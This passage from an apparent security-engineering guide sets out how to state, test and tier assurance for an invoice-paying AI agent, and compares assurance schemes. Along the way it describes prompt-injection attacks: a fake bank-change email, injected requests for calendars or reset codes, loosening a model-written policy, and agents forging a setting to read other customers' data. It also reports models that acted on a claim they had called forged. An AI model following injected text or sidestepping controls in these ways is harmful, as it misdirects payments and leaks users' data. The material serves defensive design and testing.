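The study's single author built the defences, the testbed and most of the attacks. The testbed is small, and most runs used one model, DeepSeek-chat. Language models from one family checked the levels, so their agreement doesn't show that the levels are right. The official AgentDojo checks also missed 11 successful attacks. On banking, the difference between the two stacks (three successes against 11) falls just short of statistical significance. The percentages therefore deserve little weight, but they don't affect the main point, which is that a company that sees no successful attacks should ask what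 would have to change for one to succeed.

### Replacing the model with a script

Testers can more directly test claims that should hold whatever the model writes by replacing the model with a script that issues tool calls an attacker would choose. If the objective fails, it depended on the model's behavior.

1. Connect the script to the harness in place of the model. Keep the tools, permissions and enforcement points as they are in service, but use a test bank account and copied data.
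2. Have the script make every harmful call the team can think of, including malformed calls and calls in unusual orders.
3. Look for the forbidden effect in the payment ledger, the database and the sent mail. The tools' own replies aren't enough, because a tool could report an error after it has acted.

Baig and colleagues also design for an attacker who has complete control over which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, and they require the security objective to hold anyway. They argue that if a defence works even when the agent is completely compromised, evidence of how hard the agent is to compromise adds nothing to it.

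For the invoice agent, the script could start with these calls.

| Objective | What the script tries | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Adds an account number to a payment, edits a supplier's bank details, sends an order straight to the bank | No money reaches an unverified account, and no record changes |
| Loss ceiling | Pays $5,001, makes 40 payments before midnight and one after, submits 41 at the same instant | At most 40 payments of at most $5,000 go through before the next sign-off |
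| Confidentiality | Requests supplier 18's prices while answering supplier 17, replies to an address not on file | The script receives no prices, and no email leaves |
| Third parties | Sends free text, hides a request for money in a field meant for an invoice number | Only the sentences that employees wrote go out |

The simultaneous payments matter because a service might check the count for all 41 payments before it records any of them. The script can't test the clerk, so the company should also show the clerk the ledger that the script leaves behind. The script also can't test availability, because that depends on the model reading invoices correctly.

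Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran a similar test with 13 tasks and 12 tools. They simulated a model that always obeys the attacker and tries every variant of every attack. Defences based on prompts and detectors let severe actions through every time, which follows from the set-up because no other control blocked them. The strictest monitor, which allowed only what the user's task required, let no severe actions through, but lesser harm still occurred in 23% of runs, such as a false report in a permitted file or a phishing link in a permitted email. The invoice agent's third-party objective has the same weakness, so its emails use only sentences written in advance.

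The quality of the script matters a lot. Aljumaily and colleagues tested four monitors against 33 working attack variants. A monitor that checked only the tool's name would have admitted 27, one with simple argument checks 18, one with hardened checks six, and the strictest monitor one. Against an attacker who made a single attempt without varying the arguments, the simple and hardened checks each let through 15% of attacks, so a script with only obvious calls would have shown no difference between them. When the attacker could vary the arguments over 25 attempts, the simple checks let through 85% and the hardened checks 31%.

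The script must also be able to do everything the model could do, including running code or writing files if the agent allowed it. In an experiment by Baig and colleagues, agents had no tool that could request another customer's data, but in 12 of 56 trials they got it by forging the setting that determined whose data they could read. A script that only called the listed tools would have missed this.

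Passing the test doesn't prove that the objective is met, because the script covers only the cases its writers thought of. But ordinary software can usually be made to give the same answer to the same call in the same state, so its refusal is better evidence than a model's refusal, and the reason for it can be explained. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) reports that a gate rejected all 14,378 distinct forged clearances that a language model wrote for it. A valid clearance needs a secret key that the model never had, which is a better reason for confidence in the gate than the number of rejections.

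### When to reopen the register

An assessment holds only for what it covered. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, that means a specific version of the trusted components, a specific set of requests with their meanings, and a policy written for them. The statements about controls and assumptions in a security argument describe particular software and people. After a change, the reasoning may still be valid, but nobody knows whether the statements are still true.

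Five kinds of event should reopen the invoice agent's register:

- **A new model version.** The payee argument never mentions the model, so it stands. The availability figure needs a new sample of invoices.
- **A new tool.** If the agent gains a tool for issuing refunds, the team has to trace the new paths from email to money and add refunds to the script.
- **A new data source.** If suppliers can upload delivery notes, outsiders can write to another place that the agent reads.
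- **A new permission.** If a fifth employee may edit bank details, assumptions D2 and D3 now cover that person too.
- **An incident.** This includes near-misses and other companies' incidents, if they relied on an assumption that is also in the register.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) illustrates why changing the model matters when a design relies on the model's judgement. Some models carried out an action even after stating that the claim authorising it was forged. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act once they had detected the forgery. A company that switched from one of these two to another model could lose that protection without changing anything else.

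Owners will miss some changes. Dykstra suggests measuring "invalidation latency", the time between a change and the organisation recognising that earlier evidence no longer applies. Auditors deliberately change something, for example by altering a prompt, updating a software dependency or switching off a log, and see whether anyone flags the affected claims. The head of IT could give a test account permission to edit bank details in the copied database and time how long the head of purchasing takes to hear about it. Dykstra reports no trial of the method, but it takes little effort to try.

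Some assumptions also stop being true without any specific event. For example, the clerk may gradually take on other work and spend less time on the ledger. Each row should therefore have a date by which its owner rechecks it, even if nothing seems to have changed.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who didn't build the system can use these questions to accept or reject its statement of objectives and assumptions.

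1. Does each objective name what it protects, the effect, the conditions, the adversary and the tolerated loss, without naming a mechanism?
2. Could someone find out whether the objective had been broken, and from which records?
3. Does each assumption name a component, a property, the conditions and an owner who has agreed to answer for it?
4. Does the objective follow from the assumptions and controls, or can the reviewer describe a case where all of them hold and the objective still fails?
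5. Could the evidence for each assumption have shown that it was false?
6. Does the evidence come from a source that the agent can't alter?
7. If an objective supposedly doesn't depend on the model, has someone replaced the model with a script?
8. If an assumption includes a failure rate, how many independent trials support it, and did the attackers adapt to the defence?
9. Does the statement list what nobody has tested, and has the person accountable for the loss accepted that list in writing?
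10. Has any reopening event occurred since the date of the evidence?

If the statement fails any of the first four questions, the reviewer should reject it, because testing can't fix an unclear objective or a gap in the argument. If it fails a later question, the team can gather the missing evidence or make a smaller claim.

The invoice agent's loss ceiling would fail question 5 today because nobody has tested the clerk. But if the company starts with five payments between sign-offs, totaling at most 25,000 dollars, the loss would exceed the 200,000-dollar ceiling only if the clerk missed the fraud at eight checks in a row. Because the clerk would have eight chances to notice a fraud instead of one, the company can begin with weaker evidence about the clerk. The payee objective has no such margin. Even if the script never redirects a payment and the employees recognize every false notice,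 the head of finance still has to accept in writing that an employee might one day be fooled.

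## How existing schemes define their assurance levels

A company that buys parts of its agent system often can't inspect the evidence behind them. Suppliers offer it a level instead, such as "EAL4" for a payment service or "AAL-1" for an audit of the model's developer. Before relying on a level, the company needs to know which of four things it measures:

- the strength of the attacker that the system should withstand;
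- the depth of the examination that somebody carried out;
- the mechanisms that the system must contain;
- the failure rate that the scheme tolerates.

Most schemes mix at least two of these, and buyers easily mistake one for another.

### Depth of examination

The Common Criteria product-evaluation standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). ISO/IEC kept all seven in the new edition of the part that defines them, published in April 2026. In the 2022 text, assurance rises from one level to the next through "increasing rigour, scope and/or depth" and added requirements. The scale balances the assurance gained against the cost of gaining it.

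| Level | What evaluators newly examine | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as customers receive it, and its manuals | Search for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | A basic description of the architecture, and the developer's tests | Attacker with basic potential |
| EAL3 | More of the design, and the security of the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | The modular design and the implementation | Enhanced-basic |
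| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formal representations of the design, and all of the developer's test results | High |

The attacker gets stronger as the level rises, but not at every step. Between EAL2 and EAL3, and between EAL6 and EAL7, only the examination changes. An author may add requirements to a level, as the plus sign in "EAL4+" indicates, but can't claim a level with one of its components missing. A seller therefore can't claim EAL4 without the penetration tests.

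EAL1 is weaker than its place on the scale suggests, because the author may list the product's security functions without deriving them from threats and objectives. The evaluation then can't reveal that the list omits something important. EAL7, the highest level, is currently practical only for products with tightly focused security functions. The invoice agent's payment service, which checks an order, a total and a count, might be small enough, but the whole agent system is certainly too large.

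An EAL doesn't specify what the product has to do. According to Microsoft Press' *Microsoft Windows Security*, the Common Criteria removed the link between functionality and assurance in TCSEC, an older US scheme. Evaluators can therefore examine a modest claim very thoroughly. Windows 2000, Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Vista Enterprise all received EAL4+ in this way, under the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a set of requirements.

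NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and threats limited to inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It isn't intended to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that the same management controls every other system the computer communicates with, which isn't true of a Windows computer connected to the internet.

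A buyer who took EAL4+ as a measure of how well Windows would resist internet attackers was therefore misreading it. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) explained that an EAL4 rating gives more confidence than EAL2 that a product performs as advertised, but doesn't necessarily mean the product is more secure. The METU OpenCourseWare course *Data Protection and Security* recommends writing the Windows 2000 rating as "CAPP/EAL4", which at least identifies the profile to look up.

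If evaluators accepted a vendor's assumption that everyone who emails its invoice agent is honest, the agent could likewise earn a high assurance level and still fall for the bank-change fraud.

### Strength of attacker

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power stations, defines four security levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and generic skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same kind of means and knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation.

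The series separates the level that a plant's owner wants, the level that a component can support and the level that the installed system achieves. This distinction is useful because a controller capable of level 3 won't give a plant level 3 protection if the engineer who installs it leaves the default password in place.

RAND, a US research organisation, applied a similar idea to the theft of model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels correspond to these attackers:

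- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals who take opportunities as they arise;
- SL3: crime syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations;
- SL5: the most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations.

For SL1, RAND assumes the attacker is one capable person with several days and up to $1,000. For SL5, it assumes 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. It also recommends security measures for each level.

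Attacker-based levels fit well with security objectives, since each objective already specifies an adversary. Buyers can also understand them by thinking about who might want to attack. But a test can't reproduce an attacker with a billion-dollar budget, so a claim to have reached SL5 would rest largely on expert judgement that the recommended measures are enough. An assessor would probably end up checking for those measures, which would make the level close to a list of mechanisms labelled by attacker.

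A level also covers only the assets in its definition. A developer at SL5 would protect its model's weights extremely well against theft, but the model could still follow an instruction in a stranger's email.

### Required mechanisms

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three authentication assurance levels for people who log in to government services. In NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, the chapter that defines them, the levels stand for basic, high and very high confidence that the person logging in controls the right authenticator, such as a password or a security key. That describes an outcome, but a service reaches a level by meeting requirements like these:

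| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication factors | One is enough | Two | Two, one of them a cryptographic key |
| Resistance to phishing | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
| Exportable private key | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Longest time before logging in again | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours |

Phishing resistance is a property, so a new kind of authenticator could qualify by resisting phishing. The list of permitted authenticators is closer to a list of mechanisms. The scheme therefore combines properties and mechanisms, and its requirements become stricter at higher levels.

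An attacker can still log in to an account protected at AAL2, although people often take its two factors as proof that nobody else can. If a customer types a password and a one-time code into a fake website, the criminal behind it can enter both on the real site within seconds. AAL2 requires the service to offer a phishing-resistant alternative, but the attack still works if the customer doesn't use it.

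AAL3 prevents that attack, so it would be good evidence for assumption D3 in the payee argument, that only the named employees can use their logins. The evidence would be incomplete, because a personal AI assistant could still act during an employee's session, which can last 12 hours. NIST also recommends ending a session after 15 minutes of inactivity, but the assistant's activity could keep it open.

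SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) applies levels to the way developers build software. Its central concept is provenance, which SLSA's *Tracks* explains as a description of who built a piece of software, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA's *Build* gives the levels in version 1.2, the current one:

- Build L0 has no requirements.
- Build L1 requires provenance to exist, which helps with mistakes and documentation.
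- Build L2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign it, which addresses tampering after the build.
- Build L3 requires a hardened build platform, which addresses tampering during the build.

Pairing each mechanism with a threat is better than listing mechanisms alone, because a buyer can see what each one is for. The build levels do not cover source code, which has a separate track, so software that a developer wrote to be malicious can still meet Build L3 if it is built on a hardened platform.

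An attack in May 2026 led to a different misreading. Attackers compromised 84 artifacts across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages. Several reports said the malicious packages carried valid attestations (signed statements of provenance) for Build Level 3. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) states that the signatures were genuine but the platform didn't meet Build Level 3. The attackers had extracted a legitimate credential from the memory of the machine running the build and used it to sign the packages.

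The SLSA project was defending its own scheme, but its reply follows from the definition of the level. The reply gives a buyer little reassurance, because the buyer could verify the signature but couldn't tell from it whether the platform was properly isolated. Someone has to assess the platform separately, and the buyer has to know which platforms passed.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, also uses levels in its AI Security Verification Standard. Drafts from 2025 assign each requirement to one of three levels. Meeting more requirements usually improves security, but a team would still have to trace those requirements to its own objectives.

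### Tolerated failure rate

IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) based on failure rates. For equipment that rarely has to act, SIL 1 corresponds to between one failure in 100 and one in ten of the times it is needed, and SIL 4 to between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

These numbers are easy to plan with. If a shutdown valve has to close about once a year and fails one time in 1,000, the plant's owner can compare that risk with others. The invoice agent's availability objective has the same form, since it allows one valid invoice in 1,000 to be late.

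The failure rates in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures. For design mistakes, including those in software, the standard mainly requires particular development techniques, because software faults don't appear at random as faults in worn parts do. Even the best-known scheme based on failure rates therefore relies on required mechanisms where a number can't be justified.

A SIL, like a model's measured error rate, does not limit how often an attacker can succeed. An attacker who can command the valve to stay open, for example, can make it fail every time.

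### Audits of AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of companies that develop the most capable models. They say the overlap with NIST's abbreviation is unintentional. Their levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's security is poor.

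| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, and interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
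| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way of evading detection |

The last column is the most useful part of the scheme because it works like a register of trust assumptions for the audit itself. Each level assumes less than the one below it. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, which corresponds to the reopening events in the invoice agent's register.

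They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought early investment might make them possible in early and late 2027 respectively. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI or promote such assessments, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend but doesn't affect the definitions.

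One of the scheme's examples of an AAL-1 conclusion is that auditors with three weeks of API access found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. In a sales brochure, this could easily become "independently verified as unable to assist with cyberattacks". AAL-1 can't support that claim, because an audit at that level can miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, or anything the company intentionally conceals.

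Brundage and colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Even the cheapest audit would cost more than the invoice agent's loss ceiling. These prices make sense for a developer whose model has millions of users, but a company with one agent needs something cheaper.

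### How much somebody knows about a tool

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use levels for the evidence about a third-party tool that an agent might use:

- L0 is the supplier's own description.
- L1 is a record of the tool's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection.
- L2 is the effects the tool has when someone runs it with sample inputs and imitation services.
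- L3 is an analysis of its source code.

Each kind of evidence has a different limitation. A description may be false. A network connection at L1 could be ordinary traffic or data theft. L2 covers only the behaviour that the samples trigger. L3 may flag code that never runs, and it isn't available for closed-source tools.

Ravindran and Deochake combine the evidence into cumulative tiers, from P0 (L0 only) to P3 (all the evidence). They tested the tiers on eight benign tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. The table shows the decisions of their main policy, a set of explicit logical rules.

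| Tier | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| P1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| P2 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| P3 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the policy did no better than chance, as expected when malicious and benign tools have the same descriptions. The policy had the most evidence at P3 but didn't score best there. Source analysis found powerful abilities in legitimate administrative tools, such as running other programs and capturing the screen, and the policy rejected two of those tools.

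P2 and P3 differ by only one tool out of 16, which proves little on its own. But a simpler policy based on risk scores rejected no benign tools at P2 and five at P3. The extra evidence was probably sound, but the policies treated a dangerous ability as a sign of malice.

A P3 label on a tool would therefore be easy to misread. It means somebody has examined the tool in four ways, and a malicious tool can undergo all four examinations. The buyer also needs to know what the examiner decided and under which policy.

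### Why mechanism lists persist

Lists of required mechanisms have obvious weaknesses, but they take little work to audit. An assessor can check in a few minutes whether a login requires a security key, and software can verify a package's signature. An AAL-1 audit, by contrast, takes weeks of expert work.

A list of requirements also makes results easy to compare. Two services at NIST's AAL3 have met the same requirements, whereas two products at EAL4 may have made entirely different claims. Buyers can also use a list without being security experts. For example, NIST requires US federal agencies to choose at least AAL2 whenever they make personal information available online, and a procurement officer can put that in a contract without analysing how criminals take over accounts.

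A list of required mechanisms works best where engineers understand why a mechanism stops an attack and the reason doesn't change. A security key won't give a fake website a login that works on the real one, however convincing the fake is. An injection classifier offers no comparable guarantee, so a buyer would learn much less from "has an injection classifier" than from "requires a security key", although both would be equally easy to audit.

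The other approaches are better suited to products that have no reliable list yet. An evaluator can examine any clearly stated claim in depth, including one about a new kind of agent. Attacker levels help a buyer avoid paying for protection against an intelligence service when the realistic attacker is a fraudster who uses email. Failure rates are the most convenient for budgeting, provided the failures are random.

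### Levels offered to the invoice agent's owner

Suppose the company's suppliers offer it five levels as evidence. It can compare each with the objectives and assumptions it has already written down.

| Offer | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service at EAL4 | The service enforces the limits in its specification | Whether the company's limits are in that specification |
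| Employee logins at NIST's AAL3 | Nobody else can log in as a named employee | Software acting in the employee's session, and employees who believe a false notice |
| Harness built at SLSA Build L3 | Nobody tampered with the harness during the build | Faults or malicious code in the source |
| Model weights protected at SL3 | Criminals would find it hard to steal the weights | All five objectives |
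| Model developer audited at AAL-1 | The auditors found no glaring problems | How often the model misreads this company's invoices |

The weights have some indirect importance because a thief could use them to develop injections privately. But the payee argument doesn't rely on the model, so protecting the weights better wouldn't strengthen it.

The EAL4 certificate could be the most useful of the five, because the register's only evidence for the payment service is an untested contract. The head of finance should ask for the specification used in the evaluation and check that it includes the $5,000 maximum, the limit of 40 payments between sign-offs, and the rule that money goes only to the account in the supplier record. If any of these is missing, the certificate is not evidence for it, and the company will have to test it with the script.

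## Defining tiers that no technology earns by itself

A supplier's certificate can support one of the company's assumptions, but it doesn't show how well the invoice agent meets an objective. The head of finance has to explain that to the board, and suppliers may ask how safe their prices are. A short label such as "Tier 3" would help, provided everyone can look up what it means.

### The rule

A tier belongs to one security objective in one deployment. Whoever claims it has to specify

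- the adversary;
- the components that may fail, or fall under the adversary's control, without breaking the objective;
- the assumptions that the security argument may still make;
- the evidence that someone must have collected;
- the events that end the tier.

No item on this list is a technology. A sandbox, a proof or a specially trained model can supply evidence, and a team may need one to reach a tier, but having one is never enough for a system to qualify.

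Singh and colleagues apply the same principle to test environments. They grade evidence only against a stated claim. Under their scheme, a protective wrapper around an unverified model "earns no automatic grade increase". Adding the wrapper changes the claim from "the model behaves safely" to "the wrapper keeps the system within safe limits". The new claim needs its own evidence, such as evidence that an attacker can't fool both the wrapper and the model through the same sensor.

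Some existing tiers depend on assumptions instead of products. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance a company can assume between its agents and the others they meet. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. Buying a product doesn't move a company into a different tier, because the tier depends on who controls the other agents. These tiers show who can apply a control but don't measure how well an objective holds.

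### Four illustrative tiers

The tiers below illustrate the rule. They are not a published standard, and another company could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

| Tier | When the objective holds | Assumptions allowed | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In ordinary use, with nobody attacking | The model makes mistakes at a measured rate | Realistic cases and operating records, compared with the tolerated loss |
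| 2 | Also against outsiders who control content the agent reads | The model resists hostile text at a measured rate | Attacks on this agent, with its own tools, by people who know the defence |
| 3 | Whatever the model outputs | Named software and people do their jobs | An argument that doesn't rely on the model, a test with a script in the model's place, and evidence for each assumption |
| 4 | Also if an attacker controls one other named component | As for Tier 3, but not about that component | As for Tier 3, with the script controlling that component too |

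A system at Tier 1 or 2 loses its tier when the model version changes, until someone repeats the measurements. A system at Tier 3 or 4 keeps its tier because those tiers don't rely on the model. A system at any tier loses it when a component or person named in the tier's assumptions changes, or when a failure of the objective causes more than the tolerated loss.

A system can also stop qualifying for a tier when it gains access to new data, even if its software stays the same. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Injecting "send your calendar" gives an attacker nothing that a genuine request wouldn't. If the assistant later holds a password reset code, an attacker can inject a request for the code, which no genuine request would reveal.

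### Evidence for each tier

Tier 1 requires records of what the agent did. A prompt that begins "You are a careful accounts clerk" isn't evidence that the agent reads invoices carefully. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also bases claims about behaviour on observation rather than on the model's assigned role or prompt.

A defence's name is a poor guide to whether it is strong enough for Tier 2. *SecPO* (2026) introduces a way of training models to ignore injected instructions. In its tests of three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against the SecPO model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model with the same purpose. Both models are "trained to resist prompt injection", so a rule that awarded Tier 2 for such training would treat them alike. A 13.3% success rate might be tolerable for an agent that sorts newsletters,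 but not for one that can redirect payments.

A mathematical proof can be part of the evidence for Tier 3. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same enforcement point but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any two values of the user's data that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. One of the theorems, which Dongol checked by computer, is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the enforcement point withdraws every tool an injection could call no later than the agent's first reading of untrusted text, and never returns those tools.

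The theorem has conditions. Each injection may cause only a single tool call, and the model may not decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the enforcement point's answers. The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol also lists seven assumptions about the deployment, including these:

- The model can reach tools and untrusted content only through the enforcement point.
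- A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text.
- Outsiders can't write to sources that the design treats as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations.

A company that cites the theorem has to show that its system meets all of these conditions. If a model could break one of them, for instance by making several calls in response to one injection, the theorem alone doesn't qualify the system for Tier 3. The theorem also covers only information leaks, so it might support the invoice agent's confidentiality objective but not the payee objective.

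Tier 3 usually makes an agent less flexible. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes the same effect from rules that restrict actions regardless of the model's reasoning. Dongol points out that relative security doesn't detect this loss. The company therefore still has to test availability separately.

A Tier 4 claim is incomplete unless it specifies which component is compromised, because an objective may survive a compromised harness but not a compromised payment service. To test the claim, the tester needs that component's credentials and network connections as well as control of the model's output. Even then, the claim doesn't cover two other components failing together, for example because the same administrator manages both.

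### The same technology in different tiers

Suppose a coding agent runs without network access in a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own files. The objective is to stop anything the agent runs from changing files elsewhere on the computer. This setup can reach Tier 3 if the container shares no folders with the rest of the computer, the operating system has its security updates, and a tester can't change an outside file with any command the agent could issue.

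The company then gives the agent a tool for paying software suppliers. The container still has no network access, but it now holds a live payment credential, and the harness forwards the agent's signed payment orders to the bank. An injected instruction can make the agent sign an order that pays a criminal. The container protects the computer's files as well as before, so the file objective stays at Tier 3. The payee objective depends on the model resisting the injection, so it can't rise above Tier 2. If the company tolerates no wrong payment, measurements of the model can't support even Tier 2.

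Software that checks every tool call against fixed rules seems a more obvious candidate for Tier 3. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested one such system, Progent. In its default configuration, a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading the results of tool calls. An attacker who gets this model to permit a payment can pass the check without breaking it. The phrase "whatever the model outputs" has to cover the output of every language model in the system, so this configuration can't support more than Tier 2.

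Narisetty and colleagues ran AgentDojo tasks with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the writer of the rules.

| Measure | Without Progent | With Progent | With Progent, attack aimed at the rule-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that disguising the attack as a harmless step may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds such tools. The same software could contribute to a Tier 3 claim if employees wrote the rules and no model could change them.

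A hardware enclave protects against a different adversary, such as a dishonest administrator of a rented computer. It is a part of a processor that hides a program's memory from everyone else using the computer, including the administrator, and can prove to an outsider which program it is running. Suppose the invoice agent, as first designed, runs in an enclave and obeys an email telling it to replace a supplier's account number. The enclave still protects the agent's memory, and its proof correctly identifies the program that made the change, but neither helps meet the payee objective.

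Engineers can also prove that a policy engine always enforces its policy, but the policy itself may be wrong. A perfect engine enforcing the invoice agent's first payment check would still have allowed the payment to the criminal, because the agent could edit the supplier records.

Dongol gives a less obvious example. An agent reads emails and sends the replies that its user, Alice, approves. Each approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. After Alice approves a reply but before it goes out, an injected instruction makes the agent send her private data. The enforcement point follows its policy exactly when it allows this message because it has an approval, then blocks the reply Alice approved because no approval is left.

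A better policy requires Alice to approve the exact text. The injected message then gets through only if the private data is identical to her reply. In Dongol's analysis, this is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who can also time them learns whether the two texts were identical, because in that case the reply arrives a step early. Whether the policy is provably secure therefore depends on the adversary, so any claim that a system meets a tier has to include the adversary assumed.

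### The invoice agent's tiers

Once the company has built the controls derived earlier, limited the agent to five payments between sign-offs, and gathered evidence for assumptions D1 to D4, it can assign a tier to each objective.

| Objective | Tier it needs | Tier it has | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | 3 | 4, for the harness | The script redirected no payment, even with the harness's credentials, and employees phoned the supplier about every false notice |
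| Loss ceiling | 3 | 3 | The clerk spotted all 20 planted payments, and would have to miss a fraud at eight checks in a row |
| Confidentiality | 3 | None | Nobody has checked that the harness clears one supplier's prices before handling the next email |
| Availability | 2 | 1 | The agent handled 3,000 old invoices from its present suppliers correctly, but nobody has tested it during a flood of emails |
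| Third parties | 3 | 3 | The script could send only sentences that employees wrote, and a reviewer found no harmful combination |

The second column follows from the wording of the objectives. The payee objective needs Tier 3 because it allows no loss, which rules out relying on measurements of the model. It mentions only people who send email, which would otherwise suggest Tier 2.

The loss ceiling shows why a tier belongs to a particular deployment. If the payee controls work, almost no money can be misdirected. The company wants a ceiling in case they fail, and it relies on the clerk for that. If the head of finance raised the limit to 40 payments, one missed check could let the loss reach 400,000 dollars. The clerk's test is too small to rule that out, so the objective would lose its tier even with the same software and clerk.

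A single tier for the whole agent would be misleading, though someone will probably ask for one. Counting "none" as zero, the average is $(4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 3)/5 = 2.2$, so the company might describe the agent as "Tier 2", even though none of its objectives is at that tier. A supplier would conclude that its prices were fairly safe from outsiders, but the company has no evidence for that. Further work on the payment controls could raise the average without making the prices any safer. The tiers are also only ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 needn't be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

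Using the lowest tier is safer than averaging, and it is the right approach within one objective, where, under Singh and colleagues' weakest-link rule, a claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. Across objectives, it would leave the whole agent with no tier and hide the fact that its payments are well protected. The company should show people the table, because the head of finance and a supplier worried about its prices need different rows.

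The company also has to act on the missing tier. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) suggests that weaker evidence or a violated assumption should reduce what an agent may do, and that restored evidence may expand it again. Dykstra also wants an agent's authority to narrow as the evidence weakens. For the invoice agent, this would mean clerks answer suppliers' emails until someone has checked the harness's memory.

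### How to word a claim

"The agent uses isolation, therefore Tier 3" contains a claim and perhaps some evidence, but no argument connecting them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them create only the appearance of assurance.

According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a checkable claim must specify, before anyone reaches a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

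In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim is that every email the agent sent outside the firm in March with an attachment complied with version 3 of a policy that requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment beforehand. This claim leaves out emails without attachments, but an auditor can check it against the mail gateway and authorisation server logs, which the agent does not write.

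The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the logs show one email without an approval, even if the user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. It is supported only if the logs cover every such email and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, for instance because someone lost an hour of the server's log. An undecidable claim should earn no tier, or companies would benefit from losing records.

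Even complete logs can't show what the approver understood. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats this kind of gap as a recurring limitation, since a record can establish that an approval exists but not that its content was right.

The rewritten claims below follow these principles, with invented test results.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "The agent uses isolation, therefore Tier 3." | "Files outside the container are at Tier 3: the agent can't change them, whatever the model outputs. This assumes that the container shares no folders and that the operating system is up to date. On 1 March a tester with full control of the agent's commands changed no outside file. The claim ends if anyone alters the container's settings." |
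| "Our policy engine is formally verified." | "A proof shows that version 2 of the engine enforces our payment rules as written. It doesn't show that the rules are right. Two employees compared them with the payee objective on 3 March." |
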